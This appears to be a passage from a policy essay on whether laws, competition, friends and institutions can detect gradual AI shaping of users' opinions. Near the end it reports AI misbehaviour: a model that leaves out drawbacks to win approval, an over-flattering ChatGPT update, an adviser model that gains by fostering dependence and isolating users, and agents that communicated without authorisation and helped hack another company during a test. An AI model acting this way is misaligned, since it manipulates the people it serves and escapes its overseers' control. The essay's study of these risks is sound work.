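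Tsirtsis and colleagues do not discuss the ban on manipulation, but it supports their conclusion, since a slightly warmer post about gun control is the kind of minor influence the Commission excludes. The code of practice is harder to reconcile with their view because it treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk in its own right and lists freedom of expression and democratic processes among the things a model might endanger.

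Still, those duties don't apply to developers of small models. Engineers usually estimate training computation as six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable values) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it trained on. Gemma 3 12B, one of the models that slanted posts, has 12 billion parameters, and Google trained it on about 12 trillion tokens. That comes to about 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. A platform could therefore edit millions of posts with a model whose developer has no duty to look for systemic risks.

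A large enough platform would also have such a duty. Discussing the DSA, Tsirtsis and colleagues reason that biased edits are not misinformation, which must be false or misleading. But the DSA separately covers negative effects on civic discourse and elections, which content can have without being false. X is a designated platform, so it must consider the foreseeable effects of both its feed and Grok's explanations. The Commission has indicated that AI models can come under the DSA when a company builds them into a designated service (Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*), and it has opened a DSA investigation into Grok.

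Tsirtsis and colleagues are probably right that a gentle, unintended slant is legal, but they underestimate how much the largest companies must do to find out whether their products have one. A company that found a slant would have to judge whether it was serious enough to require action, and a regulator who disagreed would need evidence of its effects.

### What the law changed on social media

The DSA requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling the user, and Facebook and Instagram have added one. But *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) describes how Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because its apps switched back to the profiled feed when people closed them or moved between sections. On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the user's choice persist or pay a penalty of €100,000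 a day.

This case supports the optimists. Individual users could not have made Meta change its apps, but one organisation with a legal right to enforce the rules could obtain an order that protected people who had never heard of the case. The DSA's audits have also made public some of the signals that Instagram and TikTok use to choose what people see. But platforms have disclosed information less consistently than the rules suggest. Fabbri found that Facebook's page on how it selects notifications left the space for the main factors blank until an update in March 2025.

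A right to turn off profiling may also not reverse the effects profiling has already had, as the experiment on X suggested. For an AI assistant, the equivalent might be a button that turns off memory. It would stop further personalisation, but the user would keep any opinions she had already formed.

### Keeping competitors available

Competition law can make it easier for users to leave an assistant, which pressures companies to fix any fault that users notice. It doesn't regulate what an assistant tells people.

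On 16 July 2026 the Commission used the DMA to specify how Google must open Android phones to rival assistants. The assistants will gain access to 11 functions, including voice activation and the ability to act across apps, on terms comparable with Gemini's, according to BTW Media's *EU forces Google open Android AI search data* (2026). Most of the changes are due by August 2027. A person who prefers Claude could then start it by voice instead of opening its app. But Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises the final decision for putting five functions behind a certification process that Google runs, which leaves Google some control over its competitors.

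A second decision requires Google to share anonymised data on what people search for and click. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) include AI chatbots with search functions among the services that can receive it. Google's first offer had excluded chatbots and removed at least 90% of unique queries, according to PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data* (2026).

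Sharing Google's click data could increase the number of competitors but make them less independent. Clicks depend partly on how Google ranked the results, because people tend to choose links near the top. If several assistants learn from the same clicks, they may pick up some of the same leanings. This is an inference, and companies can combine the data with their own in different ways, which might reduce the effect.

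In September 2025 US judge Amit Mehta barred Google from exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine, Chrome browser and Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals. He still allowed Google to pay phone makers and others for default placement.

Past experience with defaults is discouraging. PPC Land cites a University of Antwerp analysis finding that the DMA's remedies moved about six million EU users to the Firefox browser but left Google with about 90% of the search market. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels economics think tank, concludes that more than a decade of European and American action against Google's search monopoly largely failed, and recommends preventing a monopoly in AI services from forming. Several assistants already compete, so regulators may have a better chance than they did with search.

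The law can also help people take their data with them. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, people can obtain personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format, if the company processes it by consent or under a contract. European regulators interpret this to include records of a person's activity but not what the company inferred from those records. A user could therefore move her old conversations, but she might have no right to transfer the assistant's inference that she dislikes criticism. California's privacy law gives residents access to many such inferences. Someone trying to escape an assistant's influence may find it more useful to see that inference than to transfer it to another assistant.

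### Companion chatbots and American law

American states have begun by regulating the visible dangers of companion chatbots. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. Companies must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide, includes extra protections for minors, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. It defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so the law may cover some general assistants.

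Neither law addresses gradual influence on opinion. An early version of the California bill came closer, because it would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use. Legislators removed that part before the bill passed. If it had stayed in the bill, a regulator could have acted against these features without first proving how they affected anyone's beliefs.

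In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It asked officials to propose a federal law that would override many state rules, but not child-safety laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the prospect of a lawsuit may make state legislators more cautious.

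Private lawsuits can put pressure on developers without a new statute. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That autumn, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, citing news reports and questions from regulators. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

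Garcia could sue because she had suffered a terrible loss. A woman whose assistant has made her slightly more partisan has no comparable claim and probably doesn't know she has changed.

### Proving a small effect

An influence can be too small for researchers to detect easily and still affect many people. Suppose an assistant shifts its users' average opinion of a tax by half a point on a 100-point scale, and individual opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual level of statistical significance, an experiment would need this many people in each of two groups:

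2 × (2.8 × 30 / 0.5)² ≈ 56,000

That is about 112,000 people in all, compared with almost 77,000 in the large British study of persuasion. Few universities could afford such an experiment, but Meta's live tests suggest that a developer could run one easily.

Legal access to company data is therefore valuable, but it only covers information that companies have collected. The Commission can demand a study that OpenAI has carried out, for example, but the study it needs may not exist. Companies routinely measure clicks, ratings and return visits, and have less reason to ask users what they think about a tax.

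Lawmakers could avoid the need for such proof by regulating the training method. They might forbid developers from training on children's ratings, or on any user's reactions to political answers. These rules would also keep developers from training on useful corrections, such as a complaint that an answer about a candidate was false. Whether the rules are worth that loss depends on how strong AI shaping is, which regulators can't yet measure.

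### Whether regulation keeps pace

Regulators can sometimes move quickly. EU lawmakers wrote the DSA before ChatGPT existed, yet the Commission could apply it to ChatGPT without a new law. The two decisions on Google came less than six months after proceedings opened. The amendment that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules became law about eight months after the Commission proposed it, and it also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or fake sexual images of identifiable people.

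Those images had obvious victims, and the process tends to take longer when the problem is harder to see. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the DSA's threshold for added duties, but those duties start 15 months after the report. OpenAI must then assess ChatGPT's risks at least once a year. Cursor can update its coding model every five hours. If OpenAI retrained ChatGPT that often, it would produce about 1,750 versions a year.

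Regulators can check how a company tests its updates and require it to investigate when something goes wrong, so they don't need to examine every version themselves. This works if the tests measure the right thing. OpenAI's own checks failed to stop an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT too flattering.

Companies can also resist regulation. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that platforms have withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to support researchers' independent access to data, and they doubt that the EU can enforce its rules against American companies in the present political climate. However, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers, two years after it opened the case.

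### Governments as a source of bias

A rule against biased assistants requires someone to decide what counts as bias, and a government may decide according to its own views. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. That order covers government purchases, so a company can still sell different versions to other customers, but a developer that wants federal contracts may find it simpler to change the model for everyone.

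A small change to an AI's instructions can slant its answers. An audit of X's feature for explaining posts traced a slant on abortion largely to one line of instructions. An official could privately ask a company to add a similar line, and users would see only the answers.

American constitutional law limits direct orders of this kind. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the government may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. The majority did not rule on feeds whose algorithms respond only to user behavior and apply no content standards. Systems designed only to maximize clicks or ratings might receive less protection from regulation than those that follow an editorial policy. An assistant's training usually combines ratings with an editorial policy, so courts would have to decide how to treat it.

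Governments can reduce the danger by requiring AI companies to disclose evidence instead of requiring their assistants to give particular answers. Tsirtsis and colleagues were able to audit X's feature because X had published the instructions behind it. A law that required companies to publish the instructions for every large assistant, and every government request to change them, would expose political pressure as well as corporate bias. It would not reveal a slant that came from training, so outside researchers would still have to test the answers.

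The people who write and enforce these laws use assistants too. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that policymakers increasingly rely on AI to research, summarise and draft text. A legislator's aide might ask an assistant for the best arguments about a bill to regulate assistants, and pass on a summary that leaves out the strongest one. Public hearings offer some protection because opponents have a reason to raise arguments the summary left out. The AI Office also has a panel of 60 independent experts. But elected officials respond to what voters want, and voters who haven't noticed any influence are unlikely to ask for a law against it.

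## Whether the checks fail together

Leaving an assistant, reading rival sources, listening to friends and passing laws look like four separate protections. They would be less separate if the reporter, the friend and the legislator's aide had all asked the same assistant before speaking. The worry that they could fail together has four steps:

1. Each check depends on information from outside the AI system.
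2. AI systems will come to carry most of that information.
3. A single fault in those systems could therefore weaken all four checks at once.
4. The checks on social media platforms were largely separate, so their record is a poor guide to how well they will work on AI assistants.

### Why a common cause matters

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an assistant causes a harmful shift in its users' opinions, and each of the four checks has a 50% chance of missing it. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all four miss the shift is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Now suppose there is also a 40% chance that one cause, such as everyone's reliance on the same assistant, disables all four. The chance that all four miss the shift rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5⁴, or about 44%.

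Part of that increase comes from each check missing 70% of shifts instead of 50%. But four independent checks that each missed 70% would all miss the same shift only 24% of the time. The other 20 percentage points arise because the checks tend to miss the same shifts.

| Situation | Chance that every check misses the shift |
|---|---|
| Four checks, no common cause | 6% |
| Four checks, 40% chance of a common cause | 44% |
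| Ten checks, 40% chance of a common cause | 40% |
| Four better checks that each miss only a quarter of shifts, 40% chance of a common cause | 40% |
| Four checks, 10% chance of a common cause | 16% |
| Four checks plus a fifth that the common cause can't affect, 40% chance of a common cause | 22% |

Adding or improving checks barely helps if the same cause can disable them all. Making that common cause less likely helps much more, and so does adding a single check that it can't disable, even one that misses half of all shifts. We can't tell from the example how likely a common cause is.

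### Objections to each step

Some checks work without anyone learning anything new about the AI system. People leave an assistant when its price rises, and someone who follows bad financial advice can see the loss in her bank balance. A rule against training on children's ratings could protect children whose parents have never heard of it, though someone would still have to check whether companies obeyed. The claim that every check needs outside information is therefore too broad, but it holds up well for gradual changes in belief, which don't show up in prices or bank balances.

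The claim that AI will carry most information is a forecast. Only about 1% of people call chatbots their main source of news, and growth in chatbot use could level off. An assistant that accurately passes on a newspaper's report also preserves most of the newspaper's value as a check. Recent growth makes the forecast plausible, but it is the least certain of the four steps.

It may also be wrong to treat AI as a single cause. If a reporter uses Claude, a legislator's aide uses ChatGPT and a friend uses Gemini, a slant in one assistant doesn't affect the other two. But Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, cautions that apparently independent AI agents may share models, training data and systematic errors. Tsirtsis and colleagues, for example, found that models from different developers mostly slanted people's posts in the same direction.

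Even a shared slant would probably weaken the checks without disabling them. If the common cause in the example raised each check's chance of missing the shift to 80% instead of 100%, all four would miss it about 20% of the time, not 44%. Shared AI therefore still makes the checks more likely to fail together, but by less than the most alarming version of the worry requires.

The earlier checks on social media were not entirely separate, because they relied partly on the platforms themselves. Reporters looked for stories on Twitter, politicians campaigned on Facebook and friends argued on both. Optimists can say that the checks have already survived one shared dependence, and that outside criticism may have led YouTube to change its recommendations. But newspapers still did their own reporting, and the platforms mostly re-ordered what people had written. The feed experiments also never measured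 how strong the checks were. The platforms' record is therefore a poor guide to whether the checks on AI will hold or fail.

### Whether people would notice

Almost every check on gradual influence needs somebody to notice a change. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes one way people might fail to notice. A person offloads a belief when she adopts it at least partly because of what an AI system told her, she reasons or acts on it, and it continues to guide her. She can meet all three conditions and still feel that she made up her own mind, because the conditions concern where the belief came from, not how it feels.

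In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks an assistant where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, and he starts shopping there regularly. Gradually he comes to see himself as the kind of person who shops at Waitrose, though by his own values he might have chosen the discount chain Aldi. Months later, a friend may point out that Aldi is cheaper and that most of their friends shop there. This social check depends on the friends having chosen their supermarket some other way. If they had all asked the same assistant, they would shop at Waitrose too, and none of them would tell him about Aldi.

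Guingrich and colleagues define belief offloading but do not measure how often it happens. Their conditions for it also cover much ordinary learning. A student who accepts a teacher's account of the French Revolution, uses it in essays and still believes it ten years later seems to have offloaded a belief to the teacher. Offloading is therefore not harmful in itself, but it becomes more worrying if the belief is wrong and the person has no other way to find out.

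A stronger theory is that people may come to want their dependence. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people hand over decisions a little at a time, lose practice at making them and eventually find it hard to start again. It predicts a final stage, "preference inversion", in which a person experiences dependence as a preference instead of a loss. Such a person would have no reason to switch assistants or support a new law, and might take a friend's warning as a criticism of her taste.

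One objection is that people have worried about this before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations had similar fears about printing and calculators. Margondai and colleagues answer that a calculator replaces only arithmetic, whereas AI can replace judgment. They add that nobody designed calculators to keep people using them, and that calculators don't learn their owners' habits. They accept that the last difference doesn't apply to AI systems that remember nothing about their users.

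Those differences are real, but they don't show that preference inversion happens. The evidence that Margondai and colleagues cite is about lost skills, and they call it "convergent rather than conclusive". They also expect people to relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. Someone may enjoy delegating because it frees time for things they value more. Researchers could test the theory by having people manage without an assistant until their skills returned, then asking whether they wanted it back. The experiment in which Americans gave up AI for two weeks came close to this. Participants became slightly less lonely, but the experiment included only people willing to stop.

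### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues conducted the first large-scale study of whether assistants distort people's judgment. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The study covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations and the researchers worked from grouped summaries. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest, from none to severe, for their potential to distort the user's picture of reality, replace the user's value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values.

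| What the models found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort reality. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with about 5% of those about society and culture or about health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

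The rates are approximate. On a test set, the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it could detect a distorted belief only if the user revealed it in that conversation. The researchers therefore think the true rate is probably higher. They also couldn't see whether a friend or a newspaper later corrected the user.

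Users' ratings give some evidence about whether users notice an assistant's mistakes. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those in which the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, while those in which the user had acted against their own values got a much smaller share. A company that relied on ratings to find its assistant's mistakes would therefore tend to miss the ones that matter most for AI shaping.

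In the same sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in topics can't fully explain the increase. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had changed, different people had started leaving ratings, or users had grown more comfortable confiding in an assistant.

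### When institutions stop needing people

Noticing a problem doesn't help people who can no longer act on it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests largely because they needed people to take part. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If AI systems do most of the work, that reason weakens. Companies and governments that keep people in charge may lose out to rivals that don't, and the winners can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion.

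The checks would then have another common cause of failure besides shared information. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works because the company needs the customers' money. People who were no longer needed might understand exactly what was happening and still have little leverage.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic means of regaining it. They might still be numerous, prosperous and officially in charge. Even if each choice to delegate to AI is reasonable, together these choices could weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. For example, a benefits office might let an AI system handle routine appeals. If every office did this and then dismissed the officials who could overrule the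 AI, applicants could no longer appeal to a person.

Formal authority has outlasted real power before. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though he doesn't set them. But this is a poor example of rulers losing power unnoticed, because English kings lost much of theirs through a civil war and a revolution.

The researcher Tom Davidson raises several objections in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He thinks a few people would probably end up with most of the power, because people who own capital would still have an income even if nobody earned wages. He guesses that, if developers solve the technical problem of aligning AI with human intentions, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a serious objection to the claim that all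 humans would lose control, but it is less reassuring about the four checks, because ordinary users would lose their leverage even if a few people kept control.

Davidson also expects culture to correct itself, because people whom AI exploits would visibly do badly and lose status, while others would copy those who were flourishing. This could help counter an addictive app, whose heaviest users may look tired and unhappy. It would work less well against a shift in political opinion, which needn't make anyone look unwell. Culture also affects what people count as flourishing, so that standard could change.

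His objection about time is harder to answer. A slow change gives people years to study it and respond, possibly with the help of truthful AI advisers. In the invented example, suppose the checks are repeated each year and the common cause has an independent 40% chance of occurring each time. The chance that they all miss the shift three years in a row is only about 8%. But if the common cause, once present, lasts for all three years, the chance stays at about 40%. Extra time therefore helps very little unless people's sources of information keep changing. Davidson describes a similar danger in a scenario where most people choose AI systems that play down the risks, and ignore careful studies showing that the systems do this.

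Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat society as passive, because they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. English textile workers, for example, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. People who feel that something threatens their freedom often try to restore it, which psychologists call reactance. Jedlička also considers a single worldwide slide into disempowerment unlikely because countries differ in their laws and institutions.

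This is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which people lose their jobs and nobody protests. It is less relevant to AI shaping because the textile workers knew what had happened to their wages, and reactance begins only when people perceive a threat. Protest over jobs could still protect people indirectly if it led to rules that limited AI more generally. Differences between countries could also help, since a government or newspaper in one country might notice a change that people in another had missed.

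### Would AI learn to weaken its rivals?

So far the common cause has been an accident of how people get information. A more troubling possibility is that an AI system trained on users' reactions would learn to weaken other influences on them. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a mathematical reason why it might. In his model, a person follows an adviser's recommendations some fraction of the time and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Call that fraction her reliance, R. In each round, a share d of her reliance fades, and the adviser's message can build it up again by a share b of the remaining room:

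next R = (1 − d)R + b(1 − R)

The adviser's reward is the user's approval, which rises with her reliance because people who depend on an adviser question it less. In Oberman's example, a message that builds dependence is slightly less useful, so it immediately lowers approval by 0.1. If she starts with no reliance, the message also raises her reliance, R, by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. If reliance never fades, the discounted later gains total 0.097 over a 15-round relationship and 0.102 over a 16-round one. The adviser's best strategy is therefore to give only helpful answers if the relationship lasts 15 rounds, but to build some dependence if it lasts 16.

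In this model, friends and newspapers would make reliance fade, because they remind the person of other views. With the same numbers and no limit on rounds, the dependence-building message is worth 0.19 if reliance never fades, almost twice its cost. If 5% of reliance fades each round, the message is worth only 0.097, which is less than its cost. An adviser that could prevent the fading, perhaps by persuading the person that her friends don't understand her, would therefore have a reason to do so.

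That last step is an inference from the formulas, since Oberman doesn't give his adviser any way to reduce fading. He also assumes, without testing it on people, that reliance raises approval. In the model, erasing the adviser's memory of the user often enough removes the incentive to build dependence, although the user would lose the convenience of being remembered. A fixed outside limit on the adviser's influence would restrict how much control the user could lose, but Oberman notes that the people in the institution that sets the limit are users too.

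Experiments have shown much less than this. Williams and colleagues trained a model on the approval of simulated users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, and it learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them would go ahead. The model controlled what these users knew within a conversation, but they had no outside sources, such as friends or newspapers, for it to discredit.

In real conversations, Sharma and colleagues found cases in which Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave or block them. A user who follows such advice can lose contact with someone who might have disagreed with Claude. However, users had asked for these verdicts, some of the partners may have been abusive, and nothing shows that training taught Claude to isolate people.

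The same researchers also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts that invited an assistant to take over the user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the answers the preference model scored highest. This hardly changed how often the answers took over the user's judgment, so this particular training signal did little to encourage or discourage the behavior.

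A more capable system could remember more about each user and plan over a longer relationship, so if its training rewarded isolating people, it would be more likely to find a way to do it. Capability alone wouldn't create that reward. There is some evidence that capable AI agents will interfere with how people score them. Törnberg describes an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate, and about 700 of them helped break into another company's systems for information about how the test worked. But that test was of hacking skills and doesn't show that an assistant would turn its users against their friends.

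### What would remain outside AI

The worry also doesn't account for the many parts of life that no assistant mediates. A tenant knows that her rent has gone up, whatever an assistant tells her about the housing market. If it says the local hospital has no waiting list and she has been waiting six months, she will trust it less. Like the fifth check in the table, direct experience can't easily be disabled by a shared slant in AI systems. But it covers some subjects much better than others. She can't tell from her rent whether rent control would work, and few people have any direct experience of foreign policy.

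Professionals can check things that most people can't examine for themselves. A surveyor inspects the house, a doctor examines the patient, and both may have to answer for their mistakes. But these skills can weaken. Margondai and colleagues cite a study at several medical centres in which, after doctors had used AI for some months, they found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies they performed without it. The study was observational, so other changes at those centres might explain some of the decline. A hospital could guard against this by having doctors do some examinations without AI.

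Schools could do something similar by teaching children to weigh evidence before they depend on an assistant. Churina and colleagues tested a fact-checking assistant on adults and found that it left them with no lasting skill, which suggests that pupils would need to practise without an assistant.

Optimists also expect distrust to grow as people use assistants more and catch more mistakes. More than half of Americans who get news from chatbots notice errors at least sometimes. But Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may instead grow more comfortable asking an assistant for advice as they get used to it. Either could be true, since no study described here has followed the same users' trust for years. The effect may well differ between checkable facts and personal advice.

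Finally, rival AI systems may expose one another's biases. A company has a commercial reason to publicise a competitor's bias, and its own assistant could question the competitor's thousands of times a day. Törnberg recommends that groups of AI reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and that each record its judgment before seeing the others'. A newspaper could apply this method to a new tax bill by asking four assistants for separate summaries. Comparing the summaries would probably reveal a slant in one of them, but if all four left out the same clause, a reporter would have to read the bill to find it.
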